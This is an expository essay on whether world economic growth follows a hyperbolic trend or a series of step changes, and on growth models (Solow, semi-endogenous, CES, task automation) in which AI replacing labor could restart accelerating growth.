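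Garfinkel also cites modern Korea, where the South's economy has for long periods grown perhaps ten times as fast as the North's for reasons unrelated to population. If bad institutions can hold one country back this much, some combination of institutions, culture and energy supply may have held back every country before 1700. Premodern economies ran almost entirely on plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited the energy available to each person. Coal removed that limit only in the nineteenth century, so it can't explain why growth was already rising between 1500 and 1800.

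The economic historian Anton Howes, who joined the discussion, urged caution in inferring technical progress from output. An invention's effect on total output depends on the size of the industry that uses it. A much better manufacturing method in 1300 would hardly have raised it, because most of the economy was farming. A sudden rise in measured growth might therefore mean that innovation had sped up, or that it had been going on for some time in industries that had since grown large enough to affect the total.

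### What Roodman and Christiano disputed, and what they conceded

Roodman thought that Garfinkel had largely tested the wrong value of B. Any B above 0 leads to a singularity, so rejecting a B of 1 refutes only Kremer's estimate. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". He had begun by testing whether B was 1 and had only partly revised the paper to ask whether it was above 0. He explained that one could at best hope to distinguish a B of 0 from a B of 1 in the radiocarbon graphs.

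Roodman also objected to the phrase "fits the data", which means little unless one says what the errors should look like. One could fit the skyline of Manhattan to world population and assign every discrepancy to an error term. But if the errors are supposed to be independent, a test will detect the pattern in the errors of a bad curve. For example, an S-curve that levels off in 1950 will be too low every year after that. Garfinkel conceded that he had never said what result would confirm the hypothesis. He proposed that, with accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700, B should not be significantly below 0.5.

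Roodman also conceded some points. He found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and put significant weight on all of those episodes being in the past. The radiocarbon evidence was his favorite part of the paper, and he noted that output in 1820 was surprising under his own model. He still wanted a simple theory that generates repeated episodes. Garfinkel pointed to models in which an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is good enough, but these explain one transition and don't address whether there will be another.

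Christiano argued that a smooth accelerating curve is simpler than a series of three exponentials. The series has more parameters to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and any particular version of it starts out less probable. He also thought it fitted the data after 1500 terribly, since growth kept rising for centuries. He suggested that people take the three modes seriously only because of folk history about revolutions, and that it would be odd to trust that history while dismissing the population estimates as guesswork. Garfinkel replied that a transition need not look like two exponentials added together, especially when it spreads unevenly around the world. He gave simplicity less weight because hunting, farming and industrial economies seem to work so differently. His reply is fair, but it makes the step-change view harder to test, because almost any pattern of growth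 after 1500 would be compatible with that view.

Christiano also argued that most industries, such as semiconductors, batteries and farming, improve continuously as people learn by doing and build on others' work. Another commenter thought that progress usually comes in S-curves, with a breakthrough, rapid improvement and then a plateau, and that a few very large S-curves might account for most of history. Christiano's examples suggest that sudden leaps in productivity are rare. They are weaker evidence about acceleration, because the dispute is over how the growth rate changes, and an industry that improves by the same percentage every year for decades is growing exponentially at a constant rate.

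Christiano accepted that the early record offers little evidence of acceleration before 1500, and that the change from hunting to farming might have been a real jump. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same reasoning gives about a 100-fold rise, which is believable. The argument therefore depends on the estimate for the year 1, which Christiano agreed could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Garfinkel said that the step-change view was not necessarily much more plausible than noisy hyperbolic growth.

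### Five isolated regions

Kremer's comparison of isolated regions doesn't require estimates of ancient growth rates. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off five inhabited regions from one another: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island off the Tasmanian coast. Kremer assumed that people in all five then had similar technology and lived at similar densities, so a region's initial population depended on its area. Areas ranged from about 85 million square kilometers for Eurasia and Africa to little more than a thousand for Flinders Island. Under his theory, the largest region should have ended up with the best technology.

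By 1500 the regions' technology ranked as predicted. Eurasia and Africa led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Then came Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmania, where they did so with simpler tools. The last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before.

Five regions can be ranked in 120 orders, so a perfect match by chance would be unlikely. But the regions differed in more than population. Eurasia had more plants and animals suited to farming, much of Australia is desert, and a few hundred people on a small island might die out however inventive they are. Five cases are too few to separate these influences from the effect of population size.

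The comparison makes it more credible that population size matters, but it doesn't show that growth accelerates smoothly. Two of the regions had widespread farming by 1500 and three did not, so much of the ranking could reflect a single jump to farming. If larger populations get more chances to discover a new growth mode, as Hanson suggested, they would tend to jump first, which would produce the same ranking.

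### What another jump would mean for AI

Garfinkel thought that someone fully convinced of the step-change view should, based on the historical pattern alone, put the chance of at least one more jump in growth above 50%. Davidson argues similarly that even someone who trusts no explanation of past growth knows that growth has risen a great deal, and should assign some probability to it rising that much again. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky writes that his conclusions about this century would still hold if history turned out to consist of separate growth modes, though his arguments would be somewhat weaker. Those arguments rest partly on theoretical models of what automation would do, which don't require past growth to have been smooth.

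The estimated chance of another jump in the next century depends on whether we count in years or in doublings of output. If there have been two jumps since 10,000 BCE, that is one every 6,000 years, which puts the chance under 2%. But output has doubled only about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, and a century of 3% growth would double it four more times. Counted per doubling, the chance is about 40%. Christiano prefers to count in doublings because he thinks the wait for an acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. Two jumps are too few to show whether he is right, and even a 40% chance over the century gives no reason to expect the next jump in 2047 rather than 2100.

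## The slowdown since the 1960s as a departure from the hyperbolic trend

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's curve for world population reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date. For 2019, their formula gives 23 billion people, three times the actual number, and population growth of almost 13% a year. World population is growing by a little under 1% a year and world output by about 3%.

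Population growth fell behind the hyperbolic formula some time between 1968 and 1980, later than the formula's reputation suggests. On the curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before population becomes infinite, which comes to 1.7% for 1968. Actual growth peaked that year at 2.1%. The curve reached 2.1% only around 1980, when actual growth was already falling toward the 1% or so of 2020. The gap has widened ever since. Even the high version of the United Nations' 2019 projections, which Roodman cites, has growth slowing to 0.7% a year by 2100.

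### The size of the departure

Output fell below its trend at about the same time. Davidson calculates that the world economy grew by a factor of 5.4 between 1970 and 2020. With B at 0.55, an increase of that size should have made the growth rate in 2020 about 2.5 times the rate in 1970. Growth was instead slower than it had been before 1970, and the actual rate of about 3% was far below the 7% that Roodman's model predicted for 2020.

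In the stricter version of Roodman's quantile test, output in 1980 fell between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the predicted distribution, and output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th. No single result is remarkable, but all five are below the median.

Growth had also slowed for long periods before and then sped up again. Davidson compares the recent slowdown with two earlier ones, counting as a slowdown any period in which growth failed to accelerate:

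| Slowdown | Length | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| World, 200 BCE to 1000 CE | 1,200 years | 1.7 |
| World, 1200 to 1400 | 200 years | 1 (no growth) |
| World, 1970 to 2020 | 50 years | 5.4 |
| Most advanced economies, about 1900 to 2020 | 120 years | 10 to 15 |

The recent slowdown has lasted fewer years than the earlier ones, but the economy has grown much more during it. Growth is the more relevant measure, because in a hyperbolic model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, not the date.

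The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the hyperbolic trend. Davidson examined graphs for the United States, England and France and found clear acceleration in series that start in 1700, but hardly any in series that start around 1900. When Roodman fitted his model to French income, every observation after 1870 was below the median prediction, and most were between the 20th and 35th percentiles. World output kept accelerating for longer, partly because poorer countries were catching up, but that can't last long unless the leading economies accelerate too.

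The steady growth at the frontier is harder to reconcile with Roodman's model than it looks. The model assumes a constant rate of investment and still predicts acceleration, but growth in the advanced economies only held steady while they put a rising share of their resources into research. They also benefited from one-time changes, such as the entry of women into the workforce and of people of color into professions that had excluded them.

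### Alexander's cancelled singularity

The slowdown is easy to miss on a graph of output with logarithmic axes. Scott Alexander made it obvious and well known in the Slate Star Codex post *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), which plotted the time the world economy took to double against the number of years before 2020. The points follow a nearly straight line toward a doubling time of zero until about 1960, when doubling times stop falling.

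Alexander writes that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England could have extended the line and arrived at the early twenty-first century, give or take a century or two. Roodman's figures support this only in part. A curve with B at 0.55, drawn through output in 10,000 BCE and output in the observer's own year, reaches infinity at these dates:

| Observer's year | Date of infinite output |
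|---|---|
| 1 CE | 1340 |
| 1000 | 2130 |
| 1500 | 2220 |
| 1820 | 2240 |
| 2019 | 2050 |

The Roman's date is off by about seven centuries, even with a value of B that Roodman estimated from data the Roman could not have had. From 1000 onward, the dates are close enough together that the trend looks like more than an artifact of the axes.

Alexander attributes the break to families becoming smaller in the twentieth century, which ended the feedback between population and technology. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but "tractors can't invent things", so the economy lost its reliable way of turning money into researchers, though AI might provide another.

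The essay also gives a theory of the industrial revolution that Alexander credits to Christiano. The number of children people can have limits how fast population can grow. While output grew more slowly than this maximum rate, population growth absorbed the gains and income per person stayed near subsistence. Once output grew faster, income per person had to rise. On this view, the industrial revolution was when growth began to raise incomes instead of only supporting more people, and total output stayed on the same path. The theory also implies that hyperbolic population growth would have had to end eventually, even if nobody had wanted a smaller family.

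The evidence for this theory is thin, and Alexander labels that part of the essay very speculative. British output fits a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850. The theory needs plagues to explain the mismatch before that period and falling birth rates to explain the mismatch after it, so the fit is a weak test. His graph of income per person leaves out the periods in which income fell, so it was almost certain to show progress.

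### The demographic transition

Davidson prefers the same explanation as Alexander but dates the break earlier, to about 1880, when rising output in the developed countries began to make people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. This explanation fits the timing of both departures from the trend. Birth rates fell first in the rich countries, where growth in income per person leveled off by about 1900. World population growth kept rising until 1968, and growth in world output stopped accelerating soon afterward.

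American history fits this explanation less well. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. If people are the source of ideas, the fall in population growth should have slowed income growth, but apparently it didn't. The demographic transition explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it has been so steady.

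### Whether ideas got harder to find

The main rival explanation is that research became less productive. Growth economists often describe research with the equation

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ

where A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and δ sets the general pace. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way, for example by making the same discovery twice. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further progress. Better tools, such as the internet, make research easier and raise φ, while the exhaustion of easy discoveries lowers it.

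Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ·R^λ·A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, growth slows as technology improves, unless the number of researchers rises. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated φ at −2.1 from about 80 years of American data, assuming λ is 1. The growth rate is then proportional to R/A^3.1, so each time technology doubles, it takes about 8.6 times as many researchers (2^3.1) to keep the growth rate the same.

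Charles Jones (2001) had earlier estimated φ at 0.5, using data covering about ten thousand years. Growth may have stopped accelerating because φ fell sharply in the twentieth century. Davidson tested this explanation by working out what several growth models predict with each value of φ, first when population depends on output and then when it doesn't.

The first case is a Malthusian economy, in which population grows in proportion to output. Output depends on technology, people and a fixed amount of land. If land has an exponent of 0.1 and people 0.9, doubling the level of technology raises output, which raises population, which raises output again, until population has grown by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. This is far more than the 8.6-fold increase that steady growth requires, so growth accelerates even with Bloom and colleagues' pessimistic estimate.

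In the second case, population grows at a fixed percentage regardless of output. Growth then settles at a constant rate whether φ is 0.5 or −2. Changing φ within this range alters the growth rate but not whether growth is steady or accelerating, whereas ending the effect of output on population turns accelerating growth into steady growth. This is Davidson's main reason for thinking the demographic transition was decisive.

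One of the argument's two weak points is that its result for the Malthusian economy depends on how important land is. With φ at −2.1, the acceleration disappears if land's exponent is above 0.32. Davidson considers a lower figure plausible, but 0.32 isn't outlandish for an economy that consisted mostly of farming.

Roodman also has a version of his model with several inputs, in which research uses a share of output instead of a number of people, so additional machines can speed up research too. If capital has an exponent of 0.4, growth in this version keeps accelerating even without population growth, as long as φ is above −0.67. Fitting the model to data since 10,000 BCE puts φ at 0.2, which implies that the demographic transition should not have ended the acceleration. Fitting it to data since 1000 CE gives −1.3, which implies that it should have. Davidson thinks the 0.2 estimate may include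 one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research, and that 120 years without acceleration are strong evidence against it. That is reasonable, but it means that in this version the demographic transition could stop the acceleration only because returns to research were already poor, so the demographic transition and poor returns are not fully separate explanations.

### Semi-endogenous growth

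When φ is below 1 and the number of researchers grows by a constant percentage, technology also ends up growing by a constant percentage. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth: research drives progress inside the model, but the growth in the number of people usually comes from outside it. For the growth rate to stay constant, R^λ must grow as fast as A^(1−φ), so

growth of technology = λ × growth of researchers / (1 − φ)

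By Bloom and colleagues' figures, technology improves by 1% a year if the number of researchers rises by 3.1% a year. If the number of researchers stopped rising, technology would still improve, but its growth rate would fall from 1% a year to 0.5% after about 32 years and to about 0.25% after a century.

This theory can explain the American record, because the number of researchers can grow faster than the population. Davidson cites an estimate by John Fernald and Charles Jones (2014) that the rising share of people in research accounts for 58% of growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. More countries have also reached the technological frontier and added their own researchers.

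Most of these sources of growth must run out. The share of people who do research can't exceed 100%, and schooling can't lengthen forever. Population growth is also slowing. The world's population doubled between 1973 and 2021, but the UN projections Davidson used don't show it doubling again this century. He therefore expects growth in income per person to slow, unless AI can do the work that additional researchers would have done. One projection he cites, by Peter Kruse-Andersen (2017), shows income per person growing by an average of only 0.45% a year to 2100, even without accounting for slower population growth.

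Davidson gives semi-endogenous models about 75% of the weight in explaining recent steady growth. The evidence for them is weaker than that weight implies. Many other influences could have offset slower population growth, so it is hard to say what twentieth-century record would have counted against the theory. Davidson concedes that good evidence on any growth theory is scarce, and he regards the fact that income grew steadily while population growth slowed as weak evidence against semi-endogenous models.

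### The knife edge

Other theories produce steady growth without a growing population, but only if one number has exactly the right value, a requirement economists call a knife edge. In the research equation with a fixed number of researchers, for example, growth is constant only if φ is exactly 1. If φ is 1.1, growth that starts at 2% a year reaches 2.5% after a century and becomes infinite after 500 years. If φ is 0.9, growth falls from 2% to 1.7% after a century and continues toward zero.

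There is no obvious reason for φ to be 1. Old discoveries help people make new ones, but they also leave fewer easy ones to find. φ combines these two effects, which have little to do with each other. Davidson compares the hope that they will cancel out to breaking one tennis player's arm and the other's leg, then expecting an even match. Solow wrote of a similar model, based on capital accumulation, that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck."

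The economist Jakub Growiec (2007) proved that a wide class of growth models needs some knife-edge condition to produce steady growth. The proof doesn't show that every such condition is unreasonable, and Growiec agreed with Davidson about this in private discussions. For example, it is reasonable to assume that doubling all the factories, machines and workers exactly doubles output. Semi-endogenous models require population to grow by a constant percentage, which at least has a basis in biology, since people have children in proportion to their number. These models are also robust to small errors. If φ drifts between −3 and 1, growth changes speed but doesn't go to zero or infinity.

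Feedback that corrects deviations could also keep growth steady. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil (2000), faster technological progress leads parents to have fewer children and educate them better, and the smaller population then slows progress. Slower progress has the opposite effect. Davidson doubts that this will keep growth steady in practice, because the UN expects birth rates to keep falling.

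Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020) is the most ambitious attempt to avoid a knife-edge condition. Firms in the model can invest in better technology, with returns so high that output would become infinite if the number of firms stayed fixed. But high returns attract new firms, which spreads investment more thinly and slows improvement at each firm. New firms appear at just the rate that keeps growth constant.

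Davidson admires the model but finds two of its implications hard to believe. In the model, the number of firms grows faster than the population, although a few large firms dominate many real industries, and a law against new firms would send output to infinity. The model also assumes that each firm pays a fixed cost proportional to its level of technology, Z, which may be a hidden knife-edge condition. Peretto confirmed to Davidson that growth would not be exponential if the cost were proportional to Z^0.9 instead, and thought the same was likely for Z^1.1. Nobody had worked through the mathematics when Davidson wrote. Exact proportionality may be the natural assumption, since fixed costs might otherwise eventually make up all of a firm's costs or none of them.

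Davidson concludes that the steady growth of the past century is more likely than he had thought to be a passing phase, followed by either faster or slower growth. His argument is limited because it relies on economists' failure to explain steady growth, and because steady growth at the frontier is much better measured than anything before 1800. A model just off the knife edge can also produce growth that looks steady for a very long time, as the figures for φ at 0.9 and 1.1 show, so the phase could easily outlast this century.

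### Chance, or a century-long pause

The slowdown may have no particular cause. Roodman thinks it is hard to rule out that steady growth is a deviation of a century or so from a trend that will resume. If the shocks in his model are independent, the chance that four given consecutive observations all fall below the 30th percentile is 0.3^4, or a little under 1%. The true figure is probably higher, because whatever slows growth in one decade often slows it in the next, and because it is easy to find an unusual run after looking at the data.

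Chance is a less convincing explanation for the frontier data, where the departure is more than twice as long. A defender of the hyperbolic trend could reply that new technology arrives in bursts, when one advance makes many others possible, and that catch-up growth in other countries keeps the world total on its curve between bursts. Davidson considers this possible but points out that it would be a strange coincidence for uneven progress at the frontier to add up to a smooth curve for the world. If progress is that uneven, growth could still speed up, but nobody can tell from the curve whether or when the next burst will come, so the curve no longer supports the forecast for 2047.

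### Starting from today's growth rate

Roodman's model treats the slow growth of recent decades as bad luck that tells us nothing about the next decade. Davidson built an alternative, the growth-differences model, that starts from the growth rate the world actually has. It works as follows:

1. Divide history into periods in which output grows by the same factor. Davidson prefers a factor of 1.6, but doublings are easier to follow.
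2. Calculate the average growth rate in each period and divide it by the rate in the period before. For example, growth between 2000 and 2019 was 1.19 times as fast as between 1977 and 2000.
3. Pick one of these ratios at random and multiply the current growth rate by it. The result is the growth rate for the next period, which also determines how long that period lasts.
4. Add the chosen ratio to the list, so that it becomes more likely to come up again, and repeat.

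The growth rate has risen by about 40% on average with each doubling of output. If it rose by that much every time, starting from the 3.7% of 2000 to 2019, it would pass 30% in the early 2060s. The random version gives a later median, partly because periods of slow growth last much longer than periods of fast growth. Davidson also ran the model with less weight on older data. In that run, the ratio for 1820 counts about half as much as the ratio for 2000, and the ratio for 3000 BCE counts about a quarter as much.

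| Chance that explosive growth has begun | Roodman's model | Growth differences, equal weights | Growth differences, less weight on older data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2082 | 2093 |
| 90% | 2065 | 2870 | never |

Starting from actual growth delays the median by about 40 years but hardly changes the earliest dates. The last entry is "never" because about 15% of the simulated futures in that version contain no explosive growth. Without the fourth step, that share falls to zero, while the median moves by only three years. Davidson thinks the model overcorrects, since a low growth rate in one period carries over in full to every later one. He thinks the truth is somewhere between this model and Roodman's.

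The results also depend on how steeply the model discounts old data. A steeper discount, which gives the 1820 ratio about a quarter of the weight of the 2000 ratio, moves the median to 2130. The next two steps in steepness move it to 2173 and 2274. Davidson rejects discounts like these because they base a long-range forecast almost entirely on the last 50 years. But if the demographic transition permanently changed how growth works, the earlier ratios come from a different kind of economy, and a steep discount is appropriate.

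Davidson ran a related check on Roodman's own model by leaving out the oldest observations. The model's estimated chance of explosive growth by 2100 stays above 50% if the data begin in 1300 or earlier, but not if they begin in 1600. The forecast therefore depends on the contrast between the late Middle Ages and the industrial era, not on the doubtful figures for ancient population. Someone who thinks growth jumped only once would explain that contrast without a hyperbolic trend. Models of this kind that use only data since 1950 typically predict that growth will slow and output will level off.

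The growth-differences model doesn't represent the cause of the slowdown. If acceleration stopped because output no longer produces more people, there is no reason to expect it to resume until something else can substitute for them. Davidson suggests adding the expected wait for sufficiently capable AI to the model's dates. A wait of 30 years would move the median date from 2082 to about 2110.

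## Growth theory: why AI that replaces labor could restart acceleration

Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s, which most economists learn first, can't produce explosive growth. It predicts steady growth because it relies on an assumption about labor and technology that AI might make false.

### How Solow's model stays steady

Roodman describes the model as a giant factory with four inputs: labor, capital, skills and technology. People consume most of what it produces and invest the rest in capital and skills, both of which wear out. Labor and technology each grow by a fixed percentage a year, regardless of output. Economists call such inputs exogenous because their growth comes from outside the model.

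Leaving skills aside, one can write the model as

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital and L is labor. The exponent α is roughly capital's share of income, about 0.4. Doubling the machines without adding workers therefore raises output by only 32% (2^0.4 is 1.32), while twice as many machines wear out each year. Davidson imagines handing out more and more good laptops. Output rises at first, but eventually nobody is left to use them.

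Investment therefore can't sustain growth by itself. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so with a constant workforce the growth rate g satisfies g = (growth of technology) + 0.4g. If technology improves by 1.2% a year, g is 2%. A country that doubles its saving rate ends up about 60% richer, but its growth eventually returns to 2%.

Roodman compares technology in this model to an anchor that is too light to hold a ship but slows it by dragging along the seabed. He sees two advantages in Solow's choice, which left the causes of technical progress to later research and matched the steady growth of industrial countries. The drawback is that a society's wealth in the model has no effect on how fast its technology improves, although richer societies spend more on research.

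Davidson looked at papers that project world output to 2100 and found that all of them treat labor as exogenous and most treat technology that way too. He concluded that these models support steady growth no better than the raw data do, because they include technological growth as an assumption and don't explain it.

### Roodman's model with every input inside

In Roodman's example of an economy that reinvests in everything, output multiplies by 4 in the first generation, 9 in the second and 49 in the third. If labor and technology instead double every generation regardless of output, and labor, capital and skills have equal weight, output multiplies by 4, 5.2 and 6.9, and the multiple eventually levels off at 16. Reinvestment in capital and skills still speeds up growth for a while, but the fixed growth rates of labor and technology limit how fast output can grow.

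Roodman's full model uses the production function

output = technology × capital^0.3 × population^0.3 × skills^0.3 × resources^0.1

Natural resources are constant at first. Every other input grows through reinvested output and shrinks through depreciation, with these illustrative values:

| Input | Reinvestment rate | Lost each year | Exponent for the effect of technology on reinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|
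| Technology | 0.025 | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| Capital | 0.25 | 3% | 0 |
| Population | 0.20 | 2% | −0.1 |
| Skills | 0.04 | 2% | 0.1 |

The −0.5 means each advance makes the next one harder. The last two exponents represent parents having fewer children and educating them better as technology improves.

Roodman simulated an economy that starts with plenty of people, a population of 1 in the model's units, and very little of the other three inputs. The economy can't support everyone, so the population falls for about 500 years and then hardly changes for a long time. If the other inputs start at 0.03117, growth eventually becomes noticeable and output explodes around 1800, a date he set by choosing the starting value. If they start at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, depreciation outweighs investment and the economy never takes off.

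Constant output is possible but unstable, as in Roodman's one-variable model. When one input explodes, all the others explode or collapse at the same moment, and the system behaves increasingly like the one-variable hyperbolic equation. This is part of Roodman's justification for fitting such a simple equation to history.

Better technology raises output, which supports more people, machines and skills, and these raise output again. But research also gets harder as technology improves. Constant output is unstable if the feedback is stronger than the growing difficulty of research.

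With Roodman's exponents, one doubling of technology eventually makes the economy 1,024 times as large, as in the Malthusian economy with a land exponent of 0.1. Growth would avoid instability only if the next doubling at the same speed required at least 1,024 times as much research. That corresponds to a returns-to-research exponent, φ, of −9.

American data from 1930 to 2015 suggest a value of about −3, which means each doubling of technology multiplies the required research by 16. This is more pessimistic than Bloom and colleagues' estimate of −2.1, which measures research in people. Roodman's model measures research in output, so he redid their calculation with research spending adjusted for consumer prices instead of researchers' wages.

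The gap between −3 and −9 is wide mostly because natural resources have a small weight. If their exponent is w, the threshold is −(1 − w)/w, which is −9 when w is 0.1, −4 when w is 0.2 and −3 when w is 0.25. The American estimate would therefore be at the threshold if resources mattered two and a half times as much as Roodman assumed.

### When growth uses up natural resources

Roodman then let the economy deplete its resources. The stock of resources starts at 1, grows by 0.1% a year as sunlight renews the biosphere, and shrinks each year by an amount equal to 1% of output. Resources increase while output is less than a tenth of the stock, which brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But as output takes off, it uses resources much faster than they recover, and both fall to zero almost immediately.

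The simulated economy keeps taking an amount equal to 1% of output from the resource stock, however little remains, until the stock runs out. Resources have an exponent of 0.1, so losing 99.9% of them would only halve output, but losing all of them reduces it to zero. People in the model don't respond to the shortage, which is why Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. He also mentions clean energy as a way around such limits. He uses the scenario to show that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without predicting that it will continue forever.

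### AI as labor and AI as capital

Population is the weak point of Roodman's model as a forecast, because additional output no longer leads to additional people in richer countries. Davidson describes two ways AI could make up for this.

The first treats AI as labor. He imagines Google announcing robots that can do any task a person can do, for less money. Total labor is then human labor plus robot labor, and companies can use output to build more robots. More output again leads to more labor, as it did before the demographic transition, and the old loop between output and ideas returns with AI systems in place of people. Anyone who accepts that this loop sped up growth in the past has a reason to expect it to do so again.

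The second argument treats AI as capital and doesn't depend on any theory of ancient growth. Today, adding more laptops eventually requires more people to use them. An AI system could replace both the laptop and its user, so adding capital would no longer bring sharply diminishing returns. Davidson takes models that economists built to explain growth since 1900, assumes that capital can substitute for labor much more easily, and finds that growth typically accelerates.

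This second argument is harder for a sceptic to dismiss. If growth jumped only once, around the industrial revolution, the analogy with earlier population growth is much weaker, but replacing workers with machines still has the same effect in Solow's model.

### The simplest case: output made by capital alone

Suppose machines can do everything, so that Y = A·K. A is now the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. If people reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

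s·A − d

In Solow's model, this rate falls as capital accumulates, because there are fewer workers per machine. Here it does not fall. If every $100 of machines produces $40 a year and people reinvest a quarter of that output, they add 10% to the capital stock each year. If 5% of the machines wear out each year, capital grows by 5% a year for as long as those numbers hold.

Better technology raises A, and therefore the growth rate as well as the level of output. Output grows at the rate of capital plus the rate of technology, which gives these figures:

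| Years after full automation | Technology constant | Technology improves 1% a year | Technology improves 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 25 | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 50 | 5% | 12% | 24% |
| 75 | 5% | 17% | 41% |
| 100 | 5% | 23% | 69% |

If technology improves at a fixed 2% a year, growth passes 30% after about 60 years and keeps rising without limit, though output stays finite at every date. If progress stopped, growth would stay at whatever s·A − d had reached. Davidson notes that this result requires technology that makes capital more productive. It also requires constant returns, meaning that doubling capital and labor doubles output.

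The starting figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If $100 of machines produced only $20 a year, reinvestment would just replace what wore out, and capital wouldn't grow. Even machines that can do every job would produce fast growth only if they were cheap relative to what they produce.

### When infinite output gets a date

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) calls growth of the kind in the table a Type I explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The difference depends on what drives technological progress. In the table, technology improves at a fixed pace regardless of output. If machines also do the research, higher output can speed up technological progress, which raises output further.

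Let research use a share r of output, so that technology rises by r·Y·A^φ a year, and ignore depreciation. Capital rises by s·Y in the same year. Each additional unit of capital therefore comes with (r/s)·A^φ of additional technology. Adding these up over time, technology ends up proportional to K^(1/(1−φ)) for any φ below 1. The growth rate of capital, s·A, then rises as a power of K. In terms of output, this is the hyperbolic equation, with

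B = 1/(2 − φ)

B is above 0 however negative φ is, so there is always a singularity date. Hard research only delays it. For an economy on this path that is growing by 5% a year:

| φ | Capital needed for each doubling of technology | B | Years until 30% growth | Years until infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as much | 0.5 | 33 | 40 |
| −3 | 16 times as much | 0.2 | 83 | 100 |
| −9 | 1,024 times as much | 0.09 | 183 | 220 |

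Acceleration is no longer guaranteed if production also depends on a fixed input. If output is A·K^0.9, with land or energy accounting for the remaining 0.1, growth accelerates only when φ is above −9, the same threshold as in Roodman's model.

Automating research alone does much less. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which capital produces all the ideas but people still make all the goods. Growth there leads to a singularity if φ is above 0, but Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at −2.1. On that estimate, machines that could do all of science but couldn't replace other workers would not cause a singularity.

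### The elasticity of substitution

Real machines replace people in only some jobs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital can replace labor. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, σ is 2. Output for a given σ follows the CES formula, which Hanson used to join his growth modes.

The value 1 is the dividing line. With one unit of labor and equal weights on the two inputs, output changes with capital as follows:

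| Capital | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 | 501 |

When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of labor limits output (here, to 2) no matter how many machines there are. When σ is above 1, output has no limit and eventually rises almost in proportion to capital, so the economy behaves much like Y = A·K even though people still work. This only requires that some number of machines, perhaps a very large one, could replace any worker, so AI doesn't have to be a perfect substitute.

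Davidson works out when growth keeps accelerating if σ rises above 1 in the production of goods, in research, or in both:

| Where σ is above 1 | Condition for accelerating growth | Likely to hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | φ above 1 | No |
| Goods only | Constant returns to capital and labor, or φ above 1 | Yes on the standard assumption; no if land matters |
| Research only | φ above 0 in the standard case | No, on Bloom and colleagues' estimate |
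| Both | Increasing returns outweigh harder research | Yes, with a margin of 9 to 3 |

For the last row, he assumes that φ is about −2 and that fixed resources have an exponent of 0.1 in both sectors. The increasing returns are then 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the difficulty of research is 1 − φ, or about 3.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) compares several ways of putting AI into growth models and finds that treating it as a perfect substitute for labor requires an elasticity of substitution (σ) far above existing estimates for labor and automation. Those estimates describe machines that needed people to work with them, so they can't rule out a higher value for AI that works without people. But past data don't establish that higher value either, so a modeler who sets σ above 1 is making a prediction about future technology.

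### Automating one task at a time

A single number for the whole economy also doesn't show that automation usually happens task by task. Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago. They start from a model by Joseph Zeira (1998), in which automating more tasks raises α, capital's share of income in Solow's equation. Long-run growth in income per person then equals the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α. If technology improves by 1.2% a year, income per person grows by 2% a year when α is 0.4, 12% when it is 0.9 and 30% when it is 0.96.

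Machines took over one task after another in the twentieth century, yet American growth and capital's share of income stayed fairly stable. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, which makes each task essential. Capital does the automated tasks, people do the others, and the tasks the economy does worst limit total output.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines are so plentiful that only the human tasks limit output. If a share x of tasks is automated, output is proportional to 1/(1 − x)². Automating half of all tasks lets the same people do twice as much of each remaining task, and output can rise up to fourfold. But automating a fixed set of tasks, however large, raises growth only temporarily. Growth then returns to its earlier rate because the remaining tasks improve no faster than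 before.

Growth lasts only if automation continues. If the share of tasks that people still do, 1 − x, shrinks by 2% a year, output rises by about 4% a year. For output to grow by 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year, which would leave people with 7% of their original tasks after 20 years. Investment would also have to be high enough to supply the machines.

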